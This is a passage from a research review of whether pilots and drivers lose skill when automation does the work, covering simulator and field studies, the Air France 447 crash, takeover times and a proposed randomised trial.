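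For the manual test, the pilots followed a programmed route with three levels of help. At first the autopilot flew. Then the pilots moved the controls themselves, following the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Finally they flew using only the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or far enough off course to push the course indicator to the end of its scale.

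Most of the flying was good. On the basic instruments, pilots left their course once in 48 assignments during the arrival and missed 10% of their altitudes. They made few errors on the final approach, and those who drifted off the landing path noticed quickly and climbed away. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and flight director off.

The pilots struggled more in the missed approach, the busy climb after a pilot abandons a landing. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it. (The paper's text swaps these two conditions, but its table and statistics agree on the figures.) "Mostly intact" is a fair summary of the manual results, except when the pilots were busiest.

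In the navigation test, pilots flew without the flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it. They had to find their way with radio beacons and paper charts, which they had all learned to do thoroughly but had not practised recently. They still knew how to work the equipment. Of the 16 pilots, 15 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, but they had trouble after that.

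- Four pilots failed to begin a descent that they had read from the chart and said aloud. Between them they missed five altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet.
- Four didn't set the final approach course printed on the chart.
- Seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must give up the landing.
- Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.
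- Six flew the wrong heading in the climb away.

Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the listed errors. Casner and colleagues conclude that the pilots still remembered the procedures for the radio but had stopped checking where they were and what had to happen next, which the computer normally does for them.

The researchers then made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that warns of such failures. When the pilot's altimeter began to lag, every pilot said something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Five pilots never checked the working altimeters elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five went off altitude. When the heading indicator drifted, nine pilots diagnosed the fault and six followed the false heading.

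In the last failure, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen pilots worked out what had happened, but 15 also slowed the aircraft enough to set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who had practised with confusing instrument readings in their airline's training did no better. The researchers suggest that such training covers little beyond a few familiar failures.

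### Wandering thoughts

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. With the autopilot flying, they were thinking about something else 20% of the time. That fell to 11.7% when they moved the controls with the flight director's help, and to 6.9% when they flew on the basic instruments.

Mind-wandering had no clear relation to errors in hand-flying, but it correlated with errors in navigation (0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and with the number of stall warnings in the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who habitually let their minds drift while the computer navigates stop following along and so lose the skill.

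That is plausible, but the estimates are imprecise. With 16 people, a standard calculation puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 0.09 to 0.83 for the first correlation and 0.42 to 0.91 for the second. The correlations could also have a different cause. A pilot whose mind wanders in the simulator may miss a turn because of that lapse, without having lost any skill. Or some pilots may have been better at both concentrating and navigating since flight school.

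Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) note in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that complacency about a machine should disappear once the machine is gone. Casner's navigation exercise comes close to that condition, because the pilots had no flight computer from the start and their thoughts wandered only 5% of the time. Being out of the loop at a sudden handover can't explain the errors in that exercise, though it may still explain some of what happened when the instruments failed.

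More importantly, nobody tested these pilots when they were fresh from training. Without that measurement, or a comparison group that still navigated by beacon every week, the experiment can't show whether anyone got worse, or how fast. Some of the 16 may always have been careless with charts. An ordinary co-pilot might also have caught many of the errors.

The pilots' cognitive skills may have looked worse than their manual skills because they had been idle longer, not because such skills fade faster. Eleven of the pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none had kept up beacon navigation. Mengelkoch's experiment and the 1998 meta-analysis have less of this flaw, or none, and also suggest that cognitive skills fade faster. The claim is therefore reasonably well supported, though Casner's study is the weakest evidence for it and the most cited. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*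 (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls aviation the best-established template for deskilling and cites Casner's paper for it, even though that study had a small sample of sixteen volunteers.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris flew into ice crystals over the Atlantic. The ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at about 35,000 feet while the captain was resting. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, although the warning sounded for almost a minute. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

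Writers on automation often use the crash as their main example of skill lost through disuse. Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, call skill degradation associated with automation a key factor in it. However, the passage they quote from the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigators, lists a lack of training rather than a loss of skill as a contributing cause: "The absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling".

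Pilots who were never taught to hand-fly at cruising altitude had no such skill to lose. It differs from hand-flying near an airport because, in thin air, the same movement of the stick can have a larger effect and the margin between too slow and too fast is narrower. Pilots rarely do it because the autopilot almost always flies the cruise, so automation contributed to the gap by making the skill seem unnecessary to teach. Pilots needed to be taught it, and reminding them to practise what they already knew would not have been enough.

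Skill decay could still explain part of what went wrong. Every airline pilot learns to lower the nose to recover from a stall, and this crew did the opposite. In Casner's simulator, 14 of 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, so pilots don't generally lose this response. But surprise, confusing signals and a sudden handover could also have caused the error in pilots whose skills were fresh. No one had measured this crew's ability to recover from a high-altitude stall before the flight, and it's impossible to tell from the accident how much each cause contributed.

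### What should carry over to driving

Steering and braking have most of the features that help a skill last. They are continuous, physical and part of everyday life, and an experienced driver has overlearned them through years of practice. Most people with partly automated cars still drive by hand some of the time. Tatel makes a similar point about drivers in general, but notes that motorcyclists who return after a long break ride worse than those who never stopped. The pilot studies suggest that experienced drivers' car-control skills would fade slowly and modestly, perhaps first in the busiest moments.

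The studies of pilots also give a reason to test drivers on more than steering. A driver might still hold a lane perfectly but have become worse at predicting what the traffic will do. Drivers may not notice such a loss. Macnamara and colleagues argue that people who give up a task know they are out of practice, whereas people who keep doing it with a machine's help see good results and may assume their own skill produced them.

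It is much less certain that drivers' cognitive skills fade the way those of Casner's pilots seem to have. The pilots' mistakes involved charts, radio beacons and conflicting dials, which have few equivalents in driving. A driver's most important cognitive skill is noticing hazards early, such as a child about to step off the kerb. This skill is largely perceptual, and Arthur and colleagues say that perceptual skills were not a primary focus of their meta-analysis. A driver may also have only two seconds to respond to a hazard, whereas a pilot often has minutes to deal with a faulty altimeter.

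The reassuring results apply least to new drivers. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume pilots who mastered hand-flying at the start, and that cutting back on such training could invalidate them. Airlines also keep testing their pilots, while most countries test drivers only once, often at 17 or 18. Drivers are left to overlearn the skill in the years of ordinary driving that follow. Someone who spends those years in a car that steers itself may never get the practice that made the 747 pilots' skills last.

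## Whether drivers lose skill when the car drives

Studies of pilots can only suggest what happens to drivers. To test drivers directly, researchers would measure people's unassisted driving, give some of them a partly automated car for months, and then test everyone again. Most research on drivers has not done this. Some researchers have interviewed people about years of use without measuring their driving. Others have measured driving well in simulators, but participants used the automation for only an hour or two. Researchers have also followed drivers in real cars for weeks or months, mainly to measure attention, workload or how much people use the system.

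### What drivers report

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone about driver assistance, which ranges from reversing cameras to systems that steer. Loss of driving skill was one of four themes in the drivers' answers, along with a greater tolerance of risk, less involvement in driving, and changing reactions to warnings.

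Much of the discussion of lost skill was about parking. One man said his wife could no longer reverse park properly when a garage lent her a car without a camera. Another driver nearly backed their son's car into a pole after forgetting that it had no sensors. A third had come to assume that the next lane was clear if no blind-spot indicator lit up, even in cars that didn't have one.

Drivers who have trouble reverse parking may have lost skill. Those who forgot that the sensors and indicator were missing were instead waiting for a signal that never came. They presumably still know how to look over a shoulder but have stopped doing it. Losing that habit can cause a crash, and the loss may last, but a reminder might restore the habit, whereas lost skill takes practice to rebuild. A reversing camera leaves all the steering to the driver, so problems with parking are weak evidence about cars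 that steer themselves along a motorway.

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios argue that people who rely on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, can eventually lose the skill to keep a safe distance themselves. Their interviews with 60 drivers don't establish this. Some drivers said they followed more closely with the system on, but nobody measured how closely they followed with it off. Some had hardly used their car's driver-assistance features, because owning a car with these features was enough to qualify for the study.

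Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla users in 2022 for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023). Autopilot was Tesla's driver-assistance system for highways, and FSD Beta extended it to other roads. Nineteen people described lost skill or discomfort when driving without Autopilot. The interviewers asked an open question about the systems' benefits and risks but did not ask everyone about skill, so 19 out of 103 is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

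The quotations are mostly about feelings. One person was so frightened while driving a friend's ordinary car on a road trip that they couldn't look away from the road, which may have made them drive more safely. Another felt out of control going downhill in a traditional car because they were used to regenerative braking, which slows an electric car when the driver lifts off the accelerator. Someone used to an electric car with no automation could feel the same discomfort.

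Discomfort can come from lost skill, from unfamiliar pedals, or from being reminded how demanding driving is. People who have lost skill may also feel comfortable. An interviewer can't tell these cases apart without measuring the person's steering, braking or hazard detection and comparing the result with an earlier measurement.

All 19 people were talking about Autopilot, not FSD Beta. They had used FSD Beta for a shorter time, and it also gave them far more practice. One user counted 43 takeovers on an 11-mile round-trip commute. A driver who corrects the car that often is unlikely to forget how to steer, though that practice disappears as the software improves.

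### After the assistance goes off

In the doctoral thesis *Behavioral Adaptations of Drivers to Autonomous Systems*, Miller (2018) tested people's driving in a simulator before and after they used a lane-keeping system. The thesis appears to describe the experiment behind a 2019 paper by Miller and Linda Ng Boyle, which researchers cite as evidence of skill loss. The 48 participants each completed eight drives of about 20 minutes over three days. The system steered for 30 of them in drives three to six, about 80 minutes in total. The other 18 steered by hand throughout.

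In drives two to seven, everyone also did tasks on a touchscreen, such as choosing a song or changing the temperature. Drives two and seven are a fair comparison because everyone steered by hand and used the touchscreen in both. The table shows how each group changed between them. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The percentages are calculated from the coefficients of Miller's statistical models.

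| Change from drive 2 to drive 7 | Had used lane keeping | Steered by hand throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Average glance at the touchscreen | 1.54 to 1.90 seconds | 1.50 to 1.50 seconds |
| Length that the longest 10% of glances exceeded | 2.42 to 3.01 seconds | 2.26 to 2.20 seconds |
| Sway within the lane | 16% more | 9% less |
| Time to collision | 43% shorter | 11% shorter |

These are large changes after 80 minutes of automation, but they don't look like skill decay. The system never controlled the car's speed, so both groups had equal practice at keeping their distance. The drivers who had used lane keeping still left a smaller margin, which suggests they had become less cautious. Drivers also largely choose how long to look at a touchscreen. The extra sway could reflect worse steering, but a car also drifts more when its driver looks away for longer.

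In the last drive, which had no touchscreen tasks, most of the difference in steering came from improvement in the control group. These drivers, who had always steered by hand, swayed about 13% less than in their first drive, while those who had used lane keeping swayed about 4% more. The lane-keeping group had mostly missed the improvement that comes from practice in an unfamiliar simulator. The difference in time to collision had also shrunk and was no longer statistically significant.

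The drivers who trusted the system most got worse the most, but Miller also linked them to riskier driving habits in general, so they may have taken risks anyway. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite the 2019 paper as evidence that both hazard perception and manual control decline. Miller's thesis supports a temporary decline in control, but it didn't test whether drivers noticed hazards.

An after-effect is poorer driving shortly after a period of automation. In simulators, researchers have found delayed responses, poorer control, and more aggressive swerving or braking, and longer periods of automation seem to make these worse. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues tested whether the same happens in a real car, using 17 drivers on a test track. Each driver met a roadworks zone twice while driving by hand, once after a short period of automation and once after a long one.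 This design suits a study of after-effects, but it can't show what a year of automation does. Movement skills barely fade in a week, so a driver who performs badly minutes after the automation goes off would need to be tested again on a later day to show whether the problem lasts.

### Emergencies after repeated use

The most reassuring experiment is the US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022), which covers Level 1 assistance. Its 48 participants drove a simulator four times over about two weeks. One group had lane-keeping assistance, another had a form of adaptive cruise control, a third had both, and a fourth had neither. In the first and last sessions, a deer ran across the road or a barrel rolled off a truck, and each driver faced each event once.

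If drivers had become worse at handling emergencies as they got used to the assistance, more of them should have crashed in the last session. The percentages in the report imply 12 drivers per group and these numbers of crashes:

| Assistance | Drivers who crashed, session 1 | Drivers who crashed, session 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Lane keeping | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Cruise control | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
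| Both | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The changes were not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that adapting to the assistance had not impaired emergency responses. Drivers with cruise control also spent more time looking at the road in later sessions, because they had less need to check their speed. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios also cite a month-long study in which drivers responded better to a collision-avoidance system as they gained experience with it.

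However, the emergencies were so hard that drivers crashed in 80 of 96 attempts. Because most drivers without assistance crashed too, it would have been hard to detect whether assistance had made anyone worse. The lane-keeping group was less likely to brake than the others in both sessions, and the researchers could not explain why. More importantly, the assistance stayed on in the last session, so the experiment tested whether people could handle an emergency while using a familiar system. It provides little evidence about how well they would drive without it.

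### Weeks and months in real cars

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* comes closer to the right design. Thirty drivers first drove a Level 2 car on two stretches of highway, both by hand and with the automation on. They then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks while cameras recorded them. Afterward, they came back and repeated the original test, according to a summary by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023).

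Unlike the simulator studies, this study included weeks of ordinary use between two matching tests that involved driving by hand. But the researchers were studying mental workload, so they measured brain activity and responses to a simple signal while people drove. A driver can respond to a signal quickly and still brake badly. All the drivers also had the automated cars, so there was no group of hand-driving commuters to show how much people improve just from repeating the test.

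Stapel, Happee and colleagues compared one month of driving without support with two months in which people could use Level 2 automation as they wished. They recorded how much drivers used it and what they paid attention to. Drivers used the automation more than half the time on highways, but still did a good deal of their highway driving, and most of their driving elsewhere, by hand. That practice should slow any loss of steering skill. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, also studied real cars, but measured how often drivers took their hands off the wheel or used electronic devices.

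The table lists the main studies roughly in order of how close each comes to a test of lasting skill loss.

| Study | Time with assistance | Comparison | Unassisted skill before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA Foundation | 6 to 8 weeks | Same drivers, before and after | Tested workload instead |
| Miller | 80 minutes | Separate group driving by hand | Yes, but within a week |
| Stapel and colleagues | 2 months | Same drivers' month without support | Measured use and attention instead |
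| Federal Highway Administration | 4 sessions | Separate group without assistance | No, assistance stayed on |
| Nordhoff and colleagues | About 2 years on average | None | No |
| Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios | About 2 years with the current car on average | None | No |

The studies of drivers who had used assistance for years did not test their driving, and the study with the best driving tests covered 80 minutes of use. Together, the studies give good reason to believe that assistance changes drivers' habits, sometimes quickly. They are too short or too indirect to establish or rule out a lasting loss of skill in experienced drivers.

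### People who learn in automated cars

New drivers have no existing skill to lose, so the evidence from experienced drivers has little bearing on them. One of the Australian interviewees thought people should learn without the systems first, so they understand what to do when the systems aren't there. As partial automation spreads, more people will learn to drive, or spend their first years after the test, in cars that can do much of the steering.

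*Driving skills and vehicle automation* (BASt, 2019) summarizes a study of this problem that BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, commissioned from the Technical University of Munich. Earlier researchers had largely assumed that drivers were already experienced, and the study's main conclusion was that more research was needed.

*Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2018) reports an online study in which people's initial learning seemed to matter more than their later loss of skill. The finding fits the laboratory research on overlearning, but an online study can't test how somebody steers or brakes. The authors also interviewed pilots, and they list thorough initial training and repeated practice at taking over among the most important safeguards for drivers.

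*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence that assistance can interfere with learning. In one of its experiments, 30 people, mostly students, drove a racing car around a simulated track. Everyone drove two laps alone, practised for two laps, and then drove two more alone. One group practised without help, another with a controller that supplied 80% of the steering, throttle and brake input, and a third with assistance that was designed to teach and gave way to the learner at times.

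Lap times improved most for people who practised alone and least for those with the ordinary controller. But those who practised alone also had more than twice as many collisions during practice, which is a serious objection to simply switching the assistance off for novices on public roads.

People probably learned poorly because they couldn't tell which part of a good lap was their own work. The Federal Highway Administration's report describes a similar theory about ordinary driving. A driver who takes a bend badly normally feels the car run wide and adjusts next time. If the system quietly corrects the car, the driver gets a good result from a bad action and has no reason to change it.

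The racing experiment had only about ten people in each group, and Srivastava and colleagues tested them within the same hour. The participants were learning to race, and many may already have known how to drive. The experiment shows that assisted practice can teach less than unassisted practice, but not whether teenagers who learn in partly automated cars are worse drivers at 25.

### A trial that could settle the question

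Researchers could recruit experienced drivers who have never owned a partly automated car and lend them all the same model for a year. They would randomly choose whose cars could steer and control their own speed, and leave emergency braking on for everyone. Random assignment matters because people who choose automation may differ from those who don't, as the risky habits of Miller's most trusting drivers suggest. Using one model removes the problem of unfamiliar brakes and pedals.

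The cars would record how much each person drove by hand. Some people given automation would hardly use it, but the main analysis should keep them in their assigned group. Dropping them would undo the random assignment, because the people who remained might be the ones who like automation most.

The trial would have to be much larger than the existing experiments. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

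n = 16 × (1 − r²) / d²

people. Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's scores on the first and last tests. A high correlation helps because each person's first score then explains much of the variation in the last one.

Tatel's averages for accuracy give a rough idea of d. A loss of 0.08 a month, less 0.06 for occasional practice, leaves 0.02 a month, or 0.24 over a year. If r is 0.7, then

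n = 16 × 0.51 / 0.24² ≈ 140.

The trial would need about 280 drivers, plus extras to replace those who drop out. Cutting it to six months would halve the expected loss and so quadruple the number of drivers needed. By the same formula, a trial with groups of 12 could reliably detect only losses of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Real driving skills could fade faster or slower than assumed here.

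Everyone would take the same kinds of tests at the start, after six months and after a year. They would arrive by taxi on test days, because driving there by hand would be practice, and using the automation on the way could affect how they drive in the test. The automation would be off from the beginning of each test, and the drivers would know it. Researchers would score the first attempt separately, because it comes before any relearning.

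The tests should cover lane keeping, braking and following distance, and then hazards such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van. Researchers would first adjust each hazard until about half of a group of regular drivers could avoid it, leaving room to do better or worse. They would also need new hazards each time. Some should be unfamiliar, because in a second experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, on parallel parking, the clearest differences appeared when people started from an angle they hadn't seen before.

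Another comparison would separate lost skill from changed habits. Each person would do one drive while operating a touchscreen, and another with no distractions and an instruction to call out every hazard. Drivers who miss hazards only when the touchscreen is there have probably changed their habits, while those who miss them even when searching have probably lost skill. After the final test, both groups could drive by hand for two weeks and repeat the test, to show how quickly any loss disappears.

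Researchers should decide in advance how large a loss of skill would matter. At 50 km/h, a driver who brakes 0.2 seconds later travels another 2.8 metres before the car starts to slow. If a 0.2-second delay is the limit, a reassuring result has to rule out a delay that long. Finding "no significant difference" would not be enough, because a small or noisy trial can miss a real decline.

New drivers would need their own trial. They have little skill to measure at the start, so the trial would compare the skill levels that two groups reach. One group could have automation from the day they pass their driving test, and the other could get it a year later, after both groups have taken the unassisted tests. The trial should also count crashes during that year, since automation might protect new drivers in their most dangerous months even if it leaves them less able to drive without it.

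## Taking back control from an automated car

In a takeover, control passes from the automation to a person, whether or not the system prompted it. A takeover can go wrong within seconds even if the driver's skill has not declined.

### From the first sign to steady driving

A driver may be reading a message when the car reaches roadworks that its automation can't handle. The driver first has to notice that something has changed, perhaps from a chime, a vibration or a glimpse of cones. The driver then has to look up and understand that the lane ends, a lorry blocks the obvious way out, and the car won't deal with the situation. Next, the driver decides whether to brake or steer, gets hands and feet into position, and acts. Finally, the driver has to stabilise the car's speed and position in the lane.

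These stages overlap, since a hand can move to the wheel while the eyes are still searching. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the warning.

Lasting skill loss would affect some stages of a takeover more than others. Understanding and deciding depend on cognitive skills, and acting and stabilising depend on manual ones. Looking up depends mostly on what the driver was doing a moment earlier. Noticing depends on skill only when there is no alert, because the driver then has to spot the hazard unaided.

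Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the alert or the appearance of the hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. It does not capture how well the driver then controls the car, so a driver who grabs the wheel at once and swerves into the next lane still records a short time.

### With and without a warning

In a requested takeover, the system detects that it is reaching its limits and alerts the driver, whereas in a silent failure it continues without an alert and the driver has to detect the problem. Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, reserves "silent failure" for a system that breaks down in a situation it was designed to handle, and uses "system limitation" for an object the system was never designed to detect. The driver gets no warning in either case, though the difference matters to engineers.

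Pipkorn's thesis, from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, covers one test-track experiment of each kind. A hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car, so participants believed they were using real automation.

In the experiment without a warning, 76 people supervised the car for 30 minutes while it followed another vehicle. The vehicle ahead then swerved, revealing either a rubbish bag or a stationary inflatable car in the lane. About a third of the drivers hit the object, even though they had their eyes on the road. All but one of the participants were visibly surprised. Making people keep their hands on the wheel did not help. Everyone who crashed had reported high trust in the system and said in interviews afterwards that they had expected the car to avoid the object.

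These drivers noticed and looked, but didn't understand in time that they had to act, because they had a wrong belief about what the car would do. Half an hour of supervision is far too short for anyone to forget how to steer, and looking away doesn't explain the crashes either. Neither steering practice nor a reminder to watch the road would necessarily correct the drivers' belief.

Drivers did much better in the experiment that gave a warning, the 17-driver study of after-effects. They played a game on a tablet until the system asked them to take over, five or six seconds before the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed the roadworks. All 17 took over in time, none hit a cone, and they drove through about as well as when they had driven by hand all along. A longer automated drive made little difference, though even the long one lasted less than 15 minutes.

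Pipkorn suspects that timing partly explains the stronger after-effects in simulator studies, where the alert often came just as the hazard appeared. Someone already driving could respond immediately, while someone using the automation first had to put down a game and find the wheel. By the time that driver began to steer, the car would be closer to the hazard and they would have to steer harder, even if their skill was undiminished and they fully understood the situation.

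The two Chalmers experiments don't show how much the warning helped. The 17 drivers had met the same roadworks before, whereas the rubbish bag came as a surprise, and drivers in the two experiments had different instructions about watching the road. All the participants worked for Volvo Cars, although not on automated driving. Still, the results are good evidence that ordinary drivers can manage an easy takeover after a short automated drive if the request comes early enough.

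### The distance a response takes

At 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, a car covers

30 × 2 = 60 metres during a 2-second response, and

30 × 8 = 240 metres during an 8-second response.

If the driver then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 30² / (2 × 7) ≈ 64 metres to stop. The totals are about 124 and 304 metres.

To give a driver eight seconds before reaching a stationary obstacle, the system therefore has to recognise it at least 240 metres away. That is a demanding requirement. The long-range radar on an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 reached 180 metres, and its laser scanner a little over 100, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 30 metres per second, those ranges would give six seconds and just over three. (Uber limited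 that car to 45 mph, which is about 20 metres per second.)

Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system gave drivers ten seconds' warning to take back control, during which a car at the system's top speed of 95 km/h travelled 264 metres. A car can give that much notice before a mapped stretch of motorway ends, but not when a ladder has just fallen off a lorry, so a system that lets its driver look away has to handle the ladder itself.

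### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of takeover time, with 4,556 participants and 520 average times for different groups and conditions. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the 520 averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the slowest case, drivers had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it.

The differences between conditions are more useful than the overall average. The table gives results from experiments that directly compared two conditions. The rows for closed eyes, traffic and type of alert are each based on five or fewer studies.

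| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available rather than less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | 0.29 seconds slower |
| An alert rather than none | 0.58 seconds faster |
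| Second takeover rather than first | 1.00 second faster |
| Alert with sound rather than visual only | 1.41 seconds faster |

Drivers with more time check the mirrors, adjust their seat and take over when they are ready. They are no less able to respond, and their slow takeover can be a careful one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should try to give drivers enough time, and not necessarily aim for short takeover times. Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, although reactions generally slow with age, perhaps because older drivers take over promptly out of caution.

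The effect of one previous takeover is large, because a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres in one second. The effect probably comes mostly from knowing what to expect, since nobody acquires much driving skill in one attempt. The published averages may therefore be too optimistic. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, while a driver whose car rarely needs help meets almost every takeover as if it were the first.

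Other weaknesses support the same conclusion. Only five of the studies used a real car. Researchers generally excluded drivers who never responded from the averages, although those drivers are the most likely to crash. An average also can't show how slow the slowest drivers are. Groups with longer average times tended to have a wider spread of times (a correlation of 0.82), but Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe warning time.

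Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers took to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses, according to Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. At 30 metres per second, the slowest driver would have travelled 771 metres. These drivers had no reason to hurry, so their times are a poor guide to emergencies, but they matter for a system designed on the assumption that drivers will take over within a few seconds of a non-urgent request.

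### 16,446 takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou collected recordings from everyday driving to avoid the artificial setting of a simulator. Their dataset covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each recording includes video and vehicle data from ten seconds before the automation disengaged to ten seconds after. The cars had Level 2 systems, so the drivers were supposed to be watching the road.

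Most of the takeovers had ordinary reasons, such as a turn, a lane change or a red light. The researchers excluded these and any unclear cases, leaving 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was simply staying in lane or following another car. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

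It would be easy to read this as evidence that drivers have forgotten how to brake. But time to collision usually keeps falling for a moment even when a driver brakes well. Let s be the gap to the vehicle ahead, c the speed at which it is closing, and b how quickly braking reduces that closing speed. Time to collision is s/c, and Wang and Zhou give its rate of change as

−1 + sb/c².

Time to collision therefore falls until b, the rate at which the closing speed decreases, exceeds c²/s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. If the gap is 40 metres and closing at 8 metres per second, time to collision is 5 seconds and starts to rise only once b exceeds about 8²/40 = 1.6 metres per second squared. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed and the driver starts braking at the instant of disengagement, building up smoothly to 3 metres per second squared over one second, time to collision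 still drops to about 4.7 seconds before it recovers. The event counts towards the 78.5% even though the driver made no mistake.

The researchers' selection of events has a similar effect, because they chose moments when the gap was already closing. That is often why the driver took over, and the vehicle ahead may have kept slowing afterwards. In takeovers that involved braking, average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, which is consistent with braking taking a moment to build up. Most takeovers were also far from near misses. Across all events with a usable measurement, the median minimum time to collision before disengagement was 12.8 seconds, and afterwards it was 8.7 seconds.

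Wang and Zhou have no record of how these drivers braked before they had automation, and no comparison group without it, so they can't tell from their data whether the drivers lost skill. They also can't tell what would have happened if the automation had stayed on.

Some of their results suggest that drivers were still judging gaps competently. The researchers modelled how drivers braked after taking over, then applied the model to the seconds before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to intervene when the automation let the car close in faster than the model would have. This measure only slightly improved predictions of when people would take over, so the evidence is modest, but it is consistent with drivers watching the road and thinking the car was braking too late.

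Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead, and in 40% of those 323, the time to collision fell below two seconds after the driver took over. A driver who then has to brake hard may have looked up late, trusted the car for too long or met a sudden hazard. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the cameras recorded the road and not the driver's face.

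### How attention changes with experience

Drivers supervising an automated car can lose attention in two ways. They can be distracted by something that occupies their eyes, hands or thoughts, or their vigilance can fade because it is hard to concentrate on a scene in which almost nothing requires action. Both leave the driver out of the loop, and both can get worse as people learn that they rarely have to intervene.

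The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed this in a four-week trial that Reagan, Teoh and colleagues described in 2021. After a month with a Volvo system that steers and controls speed, ten drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These corrected figures come from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). The institute found errors in how its staff had coded the video, recalculated the results, and removed a second group of ten drivers from the analysis. Many accounts may still use the original figures of two and 12 times.

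Ten people are too few to give a precise estimate, and a ratio doesn't show how often something happens. But later work gives some support for the direction of the change. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) applied the same analysis to groups of ten, ten and nine drivers in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. In two groups, distraction and hands-free driving with the system increased over the month. The third group did a lot of both from the start, possibly because they drove mostly on roads where the system worked well.

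Drivers also adapt to the safeguards. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 people through their first month with Tesla's Autopilot. The car reminded inattentive drivers to pay attention, escalated the reminders if they were ignored, and eventually slowed down and locked the driver out of the system. Over the month, drivers answered the reminders faster and let fewer of them escalate, and lockouts, of which there were 16 in all, became rarer. But drivers also spent more time looking away and doing other things, and so triggered more first reminders. They had learned roughly how long they could ignore the road before getting a reminder. A fast response to a reminder is therefore poor evidence that the driver was watching the traffic.

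People using automation may not realise how much they are missing. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator experiment at Macquarie University in Australia. During drives of about six kilometres, people using automation rated their awareness of the situation higher than people driving by hand did. Yet they took longer to react to hazards, both predictable ones, such as a vehicle signalling a turn, and sudden ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. The drives lasted only minutes, so this effect is temporary, and the same people would presumably have spotted hazards as well as ever if they had driven by hand the next day.

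### Evidence against a simple decline

Automation does not always make drivers drowsy or restless. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) analysed the commuting videos from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's study in Utah. On one randomly chosen day a week, the researchers told the 30 drivers not to use the automation. On the other days, the drivers could switch it on and off as they liked.

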